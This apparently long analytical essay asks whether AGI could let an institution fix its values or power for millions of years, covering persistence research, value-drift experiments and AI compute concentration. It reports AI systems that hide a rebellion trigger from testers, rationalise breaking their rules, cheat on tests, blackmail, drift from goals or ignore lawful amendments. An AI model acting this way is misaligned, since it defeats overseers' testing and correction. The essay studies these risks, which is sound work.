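Mortality and income are in logarithms here, and institutions are scored from zero to ten on how well they protect people's property from seizure. One extra point multiplies income by $e^{0.94}$, or about 2.6. Giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could raise its income as much as sevenfold in the long run. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

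Nathan Nunn (2008) used a similar design in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*. He estimated how many people each of 52 African countries lost between 1400 and 1900, using shipping records and documents that gave enslaved people's ethnic origins. Countries that lost more people for their size are poorer today. Poverty doesn't seem to have caused the trade, since the areas that lost the most people had been relatively densely populated. Nunn later calculated that 72 per cent of the income gap between Africa and the rest of the world would not exist without the slave trades.

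David Albouy criticises the colonial study's data in a paper also called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. He objects that the study uses death rates from other countries for 36 of its 64 countries, often on mistaken evidence. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) reply in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* that Albouy has to discard almost 60 per cent of the sample to overturn their result. They also report that the result becomes stronger when they cap the most extreme death rates at 250 per 1,000.

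Casey and Klemp raised a different problem in 2018. Institutions change over time, so a small difference in institutions today may be what remains of a much larger one. In that case, the usual method exaggerates the effect of institutions. Voth reports in *Persistence* (2020) that their correction reduces the main estimate for colonial institutions by 45 per cent, which would lower Nigeria's sevenfold gain to about threefold.

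#### Kelly's critique

The economist Morgan Kelly objected more broadly that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a hundred neighbouring districts provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Two things that vary gradually across a map will often seem connected even when they aren't.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) illustrates this with 250 imaginary towns. Conley and Kelly gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value. They generated the two sets of values independently of each other, but made nearby towns similar within each set. A significance test should find a connection between the two sets in about 5 per cent of such simulations, but a test that ignored geography found one in 38 per cent.

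In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly replaced the historical variables in 27 published studies with artificial noise of this kind. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. For *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly added basic controls for geography to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

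Voth replied that Kelly had tested the simplest version of each result and ignored controls that the researchers had already included. For example, in a study linking Protestantism to better education in nineteenth-century Prussia, noise outperformed the simplest version 56 per cent of the time, but the version with full controls only 1 per cent of the time.

Conley and Kelly's later test answers much of this objection, because it uses versions with full controls. In the median of the 30 studies they examined, the original analysis gave a 0.2 per cent chance of seeing a connection that strong if none existed. After stricter corrections for geography, only two studies still had a chance below 5 per cent. The chance was 12 per cent for the Prussian study, 24 per cent for Nunn's and 34 per cent for the one on colonial institutions, whose estimated effect also fell by more than half. Some researchers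 now run Kelly's noise test on their own work. In *Environmental Threat and the Nation* (2026), a study of earthquake risk, the main index passes the test but most of its separate components don't.

These corrections leave open whether history matters. Conley and Kelly write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand." Studies of people who move are more convincing because they separate a person's background from where that person lives. Voth cites research showing that Africans whose families came from heavily raided areas trust others less even after moving elsewhere. He also cites a study of East Germans, whose attitudes to the state differed from West Germans' after reunification but should converge within one or two generations.

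Persistence also has limits at the level of whole countries. Income per person in 1500 explains only about 20 per cent of the differences in income between countries in 1998, and South Korea went from poverty to wealth in two generations. At most, these studies show effects that last for centuries and that countries can escape.

### Do rulers share power when they need people?

History offers several tests of the premise that ordinary people have influence because rulers need them.

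The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, which made surviving workers more valuable. England's Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but real wages roughly doubled over the next century, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. In *Pandemics and Political Development*, Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler (2021) found that German-speaking areas with more plague deaths later developed more inclusive political institutions. They compared geographic areas, so Kelly's objection may apply to their finding.

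Landlords in Eastern Europe also lacked workers, but over the following centuries they bound peasants to the land. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar explained why a shortage of workers can give landlords more reason to use force, even though it makes workers more valuable. When land is plentiful, free peasants can farm for themselves, so landowners can live off other people's work only by preventing them from leaving.

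Being needed gives people influence only if they can also refuse to work, leave or organise. Slave economies are the clearest examples. In 1860, nearly four million enslaved people in the United States produced most of the cotton that made up over half of the country's exports. Their owners depended on them completely and gave them no political power. Slavery there ended after a civil war. In Russia, the tsar freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs in 1861, after Russia lost the Crimean War.

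The evidence that mass armies led governments to extend the vote is similarly mixed. Britain extended the vote in 1918, near the end of a war fought by millions of conscripts, and its electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. Servicemen could vote from the age of 19, two years earlier than other men. But Sweden, which had stayed out of the war, adopted universal suffrage at about the same time. Prussia had conscripted its men since 1814, yet until 1918 it gave richer taxpayers more voting power. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) found that governments usually extended the vote to poorer men when they feared unrest. This suggests that people's ability to threaten a government has mattered at least as much as their usefulness to it.

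#### Oil states

Oil gives governments an income without the need for many workers or much taxation. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He estimated that oil dependence as high as Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Ross suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

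Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They compared each country with its own past, using data back to 1800, because oil states may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil's harm to democracy appears in the same data after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep most of the profits.

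If they are right, a government's control of the revenue harms democracy, not the resource itself. This distinction would also matter for a state that depended on revenue from AI companies. But oil's estimated effect is moderate, and a country's earlier institutions also matter. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one.

### What past change implies about AGI

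Frequent change in the past doesn't prove that change will continue. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. The comparison is logically sound, but a roulette ball settles because friction slows it, so anyone who expects society to settle has to show that the causes of political change are weakening too.

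History helps identify those causes. It suggests that preventing coups would help a dictator more than ending ageing would, and that AI may increase technological upheaval before reducing it. It gives much less guidance about what would happen if all the causes disappeared together, because past regimes escaped only one or two at a time. For example, Tokugawa Japan had little to fear from invasion for two centuries, and oil states have depended less on taxpayers.

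The Iranian revolution shows how much influence people can keep over a ruler who still partly depends on them. The Shah had vast oil revenues and a large army. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. No ruler has ever had oil fields and an army run by obedient machines, but one who did would not have faced either problem.

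## Whether AI could keep an institution's values fixed indefinitely

A ruler with an obedient machine army would no longer depend on soldiers, but would depend on the machines staying obedient. For a regime to last a million years, its AI systems would have to keep the same goals through events that their builders never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument that this is possible in their Forethought analysis. It has four premises, all of which assume that AGI exists:

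1. People can store a detailed record of an institution's values without losing any information.
2. With enough effort, people can build AI systems that competently act on those values.
3. The institution can prevent its AI systems' values from drifting, or can catch the drift and correct it.
4. An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance can stop anyone or anything else from disrupting it.

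If all four are true, such an institution could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the premises about storage and disruption solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, because it could stop changing. A civilisation that lasted trillions of years would have to leave Earth and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long.

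These judgements are only about feasibility. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution whose goals they could never change. They also think stability might take much less effort than the elaborate precautions they describe, which they include to show that at least one method would work.

### Storing values without loss

A written text preserves little of what its writers thought. People can still read the Bible, but they can't ask the people who wrote it about dilemmas that later technology created. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing a whole mind. This might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AGI that had discussed difficult cases at length with the institution's founders. Such a mind could hold complicated aims, such as keeping decisions democratic or doing whatever a particular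 group of people would have wanted.

A digital mind is a long string of ones and zeros. The simplest way to protect it is to keep several copies and trust the majority when they differ. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

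or 0.03 per cent. For a majority of five, the figure is about 0.001 per cent. The table below treats 1 per cent as each copy's yearly risk and assumes that someone compares the copies every year and repairs any that disagree with the majority.

| Copies | Chance of losing the digit in one year | Chance of losing it within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Practically certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | Practically certain |
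| 5 | 0.001% | More than 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 29% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 1.2% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.04% |

A mind would contain trillions of digits, but protecting a trillion digits as reliably as a single digit takes only 18 more copies of each. Error-correcting codes are much more efficient than plain copying, and ordinary hardware is already very reliable.

The arithmetic fails if the copies share their mistakes. If the whole 1 per cent risk comes from something that affects every copy in the same way, a majority of any size is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Even a small shared risk soon makes up most of the total as copies are added. Suppose that, on top of the independent errors, there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a faulty update corrupts all the copies. The yearly risk is then about 0.101 per cent with five copies and 0.1 per cent with a million. At 0.1 per cent a year,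 the stored values have a half-life of 693 years, and adding more copies doesn't extend it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that physical damage can corrupt many digits at once, as when a meteor hits a computer. They propose keeping copies in many places, so that only a worldwide event could destroy them all. But every copy would still contain any mistake that was in the original. Identical AI systems that consider the same misleading argument will probably all accept it, and a vote among them would then confirm the error.

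In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that software is already immortal in this sense, yet it "consistently rots". Old programs usually stop working because the hardware and other programs around them have changed, even though their own code is intact. An institution could avoid that by preserving or simulating the old hardware. But an AI system that governs a changing world has to learn about it, and what the system learns may change its values. Error correction can't prevent this, because no digit has been corrupted. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against the premise about drift than against the one about storage.

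### Making AI act on the values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem. Its AI systems would need only roughly human-level ability. They could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban any AI it didn't trust and spend years inspecting its own. And their values would only have to be close to the founders'. For instance, an AI system that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction could judge some borderline cases differently from the founders and still do its job.

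The institution could test its systems in thousands of simulated crises, but a disloyal system could behave well until it saw a signal that it could recognise and its testers could not produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, so testers can't include them in a simulation, but a system that saw them could check them by multiplying them together. A system that planned to rebel only after seeing them would pass every test. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system whenever it meets a kind of input that nobody could test, and examining its internal workings for signs of such a plan. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually develop AGI that it could inspect closely enough.

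They expect that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world if alignment proves impossible or people fail to solve it in time. So doubts about alignment are a reason to doubt that people could keep the values of their choice fixed, but not to expect politics to continue as before.

### Catching drift

Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can shift them. If AGI is similar, no one could update its knowledge and be sure that its goals would stay the same. Hanson thinks there are many good reasons to doubt that AGI will have separable values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that it may not, and their argument relies instead on the institution noticing when one of its systems has changed.

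Hanson also observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. The reply is that these organisations consist of people, who have their own aims and eventually leave or die. An institution staffed by AI could restart any official exactly as it was on its first day.

MacAskill gives an example in his Forethought essay. He imagines a dominant world power that wants to keep a complex constitution in force forever. It could proceed in four steps:

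1. It aligns an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or all police and military machines might follow the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many locations.
4. As the AGIs that do the daily work learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have their original goals.

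He compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

It matters that the institution checks each new system against the original, because small changes can add up. If every generation of AGIs changed 1 per cent of the judgements it inherited, each would look almost identical to its predecessor, but only about 37 per cent of the original judgements would remain unchanged after 100 generations. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, measures drift from the initial model for the same reason.

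#### Old values in new situations

The original copy would know nothing about the world it had to judge. Suppose the constitution gives every person one vote. Two centuries later, people can copy their minds into computers, and one citizen makes a million copies of herself, all of whom want to vote. Somebody has to explain the technology to the original AGI before it can decide whether to let them. Different explanations could lead to different rulings, and the more the AGI learns, the less it resembles the copy the founders approved.

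Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest loading many copies of the original, giving each the facts and arguments in a different order, and having them discuss the case. Copies that knew less would also question those that knew more. The institution would suspect drift in any of three situations:

- A copy's ruling clearly contradicts what the original plainly wanted.
- A less-informed copy hears an accurate summary of the reasoning and is confident that it breaks a rule that should never be broken.
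- The ruling depends on the order in which a copy heard the arguments.

This procedure could remove much of the arbitrariness, but it can't supply an answer that the founders' values don't contain. If they never considered copied minds, there may be no fact about what they would have wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the institution doesn't need the best answer, only one that is clearly not disastrous, such as giving all the copies a single vote between them. It could then avoid the question. If it feared drift enough, it could ban the technology, stop all research in philosophy or halt technological progress.

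Stopping progress would largely solve the problem, but a society that stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth. It would also be vulnerable to any rival that continued to advance, so this method works only for an institution that already controls everyone else. And if AI systems can suffer, constant resetting and testing might be cruel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention this possibility but point out that it would not deter an unscrupulous institution.

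### Preventing disruption

Natural disasters are a relatively small threat. Ord put the chance that one will cause human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions cause global catastrophes mainly by filling the sky with dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, and machines with nuclear power could keep running without sunlight.

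Human opponents could be a greater threat, but an institution with enough loyal AI systems could assign one to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year within 8 to 26 years.

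The institution might not have to watch people so closely, because it would mainly need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about computer security, because a single attack might disable a highly centralised system everywhere at once. Shared mistakes are a problem here too, and an enemy would be searching for them.

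#### Rivals

The argument that an institution could resist disruption assumes that it is already dominant. Hanson criticises MacAskill for relying on a similar assumption. He argues that immortal beings with different values could keep competing, so somebody would have to take over the world before their values could prevail everywhere. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill mentions that could achieve this is a single AI system improving itself extremely fast, which Hanson has long doubted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, so their argument doesn't need such a sudden takeover. That is enough to show feasibility, but nobody knows whether rival powers could reach such an agreement.

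Hanson adds that a power that ruled Earth would still have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that aliens could end an otherwise permanent order. The objection weakens the claim that such an order could last trillions of years, but has little effect on the claim that it could last millions.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, the writer Holden Karnofsky raises similar doubts about his own case for lock-in. He thinks advanced technology could eliminate ageing, generational change, disorder and natural disasters as causes of instability. As an extreme example, he describes a society of digital people in a virtual world that resets whenever some key feature changes. But he sees less reason to expect technology to end competition between societies, since governments with advanced AI could still attack or threaten each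 other.

Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition might end. The first country to develop very advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. If competition continues, he thinks the future could still be predictable, because the hardest-working and most aggressive beings would populate most of the galaxy, even though nobody would have chosen that outcome. He considers lock-in a serious possibility but is "far from confident" in his reasoning.

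### Other ways to make values last

MacAskill describes several other developments that could make values or power last, with or without a constitution enforced by AGI.

The most familiar way to keep an institution's values fixed is to make its ruler immortal. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. People also change their minds over time, so an immortal ruler could still abandon an ideology.

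People could prevent such changes of mind if they learned to edit their own beliefs and preferences. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become permanently certain of one faith, so that no evidence could weaken it. Ordinary people might face pressure to make similar changes, such as giving themselves an unshakeable hatred of views that their community condemns. Someone who makes themselves want to obey a religious teacher, and also want to keep wanting this, has no reason to reverse the change.

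A society could also design the next generation. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose the systems' goals. MacAskill suggests that a dictator with this power might not need surveillance, because citizens designed to love the regime would never rebel. Even a free society could make its current morals permanent in this way. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances mainly because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works similarly, parents who could choose their children's values might unintentionally end it.

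New technology would stop causing upheaval at technological maturity, when a civilisation had invented everything important. MacAskill expects the upheaval to decline before then, as fewer discoveries remain. He also thinks better forecasting would make leaders much less likely to lose power through their own mistakes.

The last development is the settlement of space. On Earth, defence has sometimes been much easier than attack, as in the age of castles, but new weapons always ended the advantage. If star systems turn out to be permanently easier to defend than to conquer, whoever first acquires them could keep them forever. If they went to whoever claimed them first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would own nearly everything, and if they were auctioned, the richest groups would. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion because, by MacAskill's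 estimate, the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy. Secure borders would make ownership permanent, but the owners' values could still change.

### How stable are the values of today's models?

Researchers can test the premise about drift on a small scale by giving a language model certain rules or preferences and measuring how it behaves after more training or long use. These models fall well short of AGI, and their behaviour may not reveal everything about their goals. But the experiments provide the only direct evidence so far on how stable values are in a trained AI system. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al., 2025) tracks how a model's expressed values change through the stages of training. For example, a model that was neutral about stopping immigration may come to support it.

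#### Training that conflicts with a model's rules

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model to choose ships for a fictional trade route. They first trained it on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about a charter that put fairness above profit. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller set of 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

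In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with choices that favoured profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, however, its answers showed about as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as the first model's did. An institution that checked its AI systems by asking them about their values could miss a change this large. It would have to test what they do when following the rules means giving up something, such as profit.

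The same experiments show how hard it is to apply old values to new situations. The charter had seven rules, but in one test the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never read the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. So reading about the rules helped, but the models didn't apply them reliably without examples.

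In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave an open model from OpenAI a constitution of five rules, including rules against causing harm and cheating on tests. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train the model to answer harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through training, it answered 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for a model without the constitution. By the end, the two models were about equally harmful.

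The model still had its rules, but before 92 per cent of its harmful answers, its written reasoning included an argument that they didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". This compares with 34 per cent for the model without the constitution. Reminding the model of its constitution did not restore its earlier refusals. Storing a text perfectly therefore doesn't prevent it from being weakened through interpretation. Human courts can weaken a constitutional right in the same way, by reading the unchanged text more and more narrowly.

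Some of the values did survive. After a different round of training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, models with the constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated written tasks. The constitution also contained arbitrary preferences for certain cheeses, which mostly persisted, and for the United States, which often faded even when the later training didn't oppose it. Khursheed and colleagues tested only one fairly small model and trained it once on each version of the constitution.

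#### Ordinary training and attempts to make values last

Training an AI model on unrelated material can weaken its values, even if an institution never deliberately rewards it for breaking rules. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Attempts to trick the models into giving harmful answers succeeded about 2 per cent of the time before this training and 20 to 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the models' original safety training kept the rate at about 2 per cent. This supports the claim that an institution can prevent drift through regular maintenance, as long as it has kept the original examples and knows which ones to repeat.

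Other methods can make good behaviour more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI devoted 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning to traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general alignment test, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the training in beneficial traits may not explain the whole difference.

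Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models at Anthropic on documents about the company's constitution for its AI and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail someone. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest this was because the later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour.

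A model's current opinions don't show how stable they are. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models to answer survey questions as most Republicans or most Democrats did, then partly undid the last stage of training. Models that had leaned Republican throughout kept nearly all their answers. Models that had first leaned Republican and then learned to lean Democratic returned to the Republican answer on 59 per cent of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats. So if an institution corrected a drifting system with more training, the drift might later return. Reloading a copy saved before the drift would avoid this problem.

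Liu and colleagues also found that models can pass on their opinions unnoticed. They had a model with political or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions unrelated to politics or religion, such as school maths problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards the first model's opinions in every combination they tested. This might help an institution preserve its values, but it also makes majority votes less trustworthy, because AI systems that learn from one another's work may share a hidden bias, so their errors will not be independent.

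#### Long use and inherited records

Values can also drift while a model is working, without any further training. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a goal in a simulated stock market and pressured them to pursue a different one. Over more than 100,000 tokens, all the agents drifted to some degree.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with seven newer models and one older one. The agents' task was to maximise profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 rounds of trading, only the older model drifted noticeably.

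The researchers then had the newer models take over from the older one after it had drifted, and showed them its full record. Several continued its mistake, and some recognised the correct goal but still failed to pursue it. Across all the stock-market tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. This is a problem for MacAskill's check because a reloaded original would have to learn about the present, and if it did so by reading its drifted successors' records, it might adopt their values too.

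An AI system can also be too stable. In another test, Menon and colleagues waited 15 rounds, then changed an agent's official instructions from maximising profit to reducing emissions. Two of the models kept pursuing profit. An AI system that behaved like this would also ignore lawful amendments to its constitution.

Together, the experiments make the premise about drift look harder to satisfy, but they don't refute it. They show that training alone doesn't reliably fix a model's values, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman never assumed that it did. Their argument depends on resets, supervision and testing. The results suggest that resets and repeated training can work well, while detection is the weak point.

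The experiments are also far too short to show that an institution could last. To be 95 per cent confident that an institution had at least an even chance of lasting a million years, testers would need about 4.3 million years of operation without a failure. They could instead run a million copies for a little over four years, but this would be equivalent only if the copies failed independently, which they would not, because they would all be the same model running through the same four years of history.

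## Whether one company or country could pull far ahead

An institution could keep its values fixed for millions of years only if it first became dominant, and no company or country dominates AI today. But a handful of companies control most of the chips, money and computing power. Some researchers think a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research. Whether the lead would grow depends on how fast rivals can copy the leader, how long factories and power stations take to build, and how governments respond to it.

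### Who controls AI in 2026

The supply of advanced chips is the most concentrated part of the industry. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips.

Ownership of those chips is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 per cent. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. By these estimates, the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs attribute to Amazon, Microsoft and Google is too high, since Meta's share of about 10 per cent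 leaves at most about 61 per cent for those three.

Some of the companies that build the best models own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all their computing capacity from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each leading developer used in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

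| Developer | Capacity in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had only about 10 per cent more AI computing capacity than Google DeepMind, and less than three times as much as SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the five companies together probably used less than half of the world's capacity, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. That share could rise quickly. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years.

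Revenue is more concentrated than computing capacity. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at about $105 billion a year in August 2026, more than half of the generative AI market. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as the two American companies, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But the order at the top has changed. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by July 2026, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion. Anthropic's accounting makes its figure look larger by comparison, because it counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

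#### Control inside the companies

If one company pulled far ahead, it would matter a great deal who controlled it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. They lose that vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

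Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that Anthropic's governance structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also leaves a small group in charge of decisions about safety and access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would make the trust a weaker check than it may seem.

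Other developers are governed differently. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial arm. None of this amounts to extreme power concentration, because customers can switch to a competitor and governments can still regulate the companies or take them over. Who controls a company would matter much more if it no longer had serious competitors.

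### How close the rivals are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so these models show what a leader's rivals can obtain. On 3 December 2026 the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best closed model on public sale had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, and the gap has not steadily grown or shrunk.

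Other measures give longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, since developers can't tailor their models to questions they haven't seen.

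Even the longest of these delays is short given how unequal the competitors are. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Having much less computing power has so far put good developers only months behind. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

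But rivals can distil only models they can use, and all these comparisons leave out unreleased models, including the leading companies' strongest systems. A delay of a few months would also leave a larger gap in capability if progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, a model 93 days behind would be missing about two and a half years' worth of progress at the current rate.

### How automated research could widen a lead

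*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether progress could speed up that much. Chan and Winter's co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

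They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a human researcher up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts and cost no more to run than today's, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

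Millions of extra researchers would not speed up progress a million times, because they would duplicate each other's work and use up the easier ideas. Chan and colleagues represent this with a standard formula from the economics of innovation. If AI does all the research, the quality of AI software, *A*, grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here λ measures how much research speeds up when labour is added, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *c* is a constant. Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates they use, put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

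Averaging across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

The same formula shows how a lead could grow. Suppose a rival follows the same path three months later and copies nothing. When the rival starts, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good by this measure. After 17 months it is about 11 times as good, although the rival is still only three months behind. If λ/β were less than 1, this ratio would shrink over time instead.

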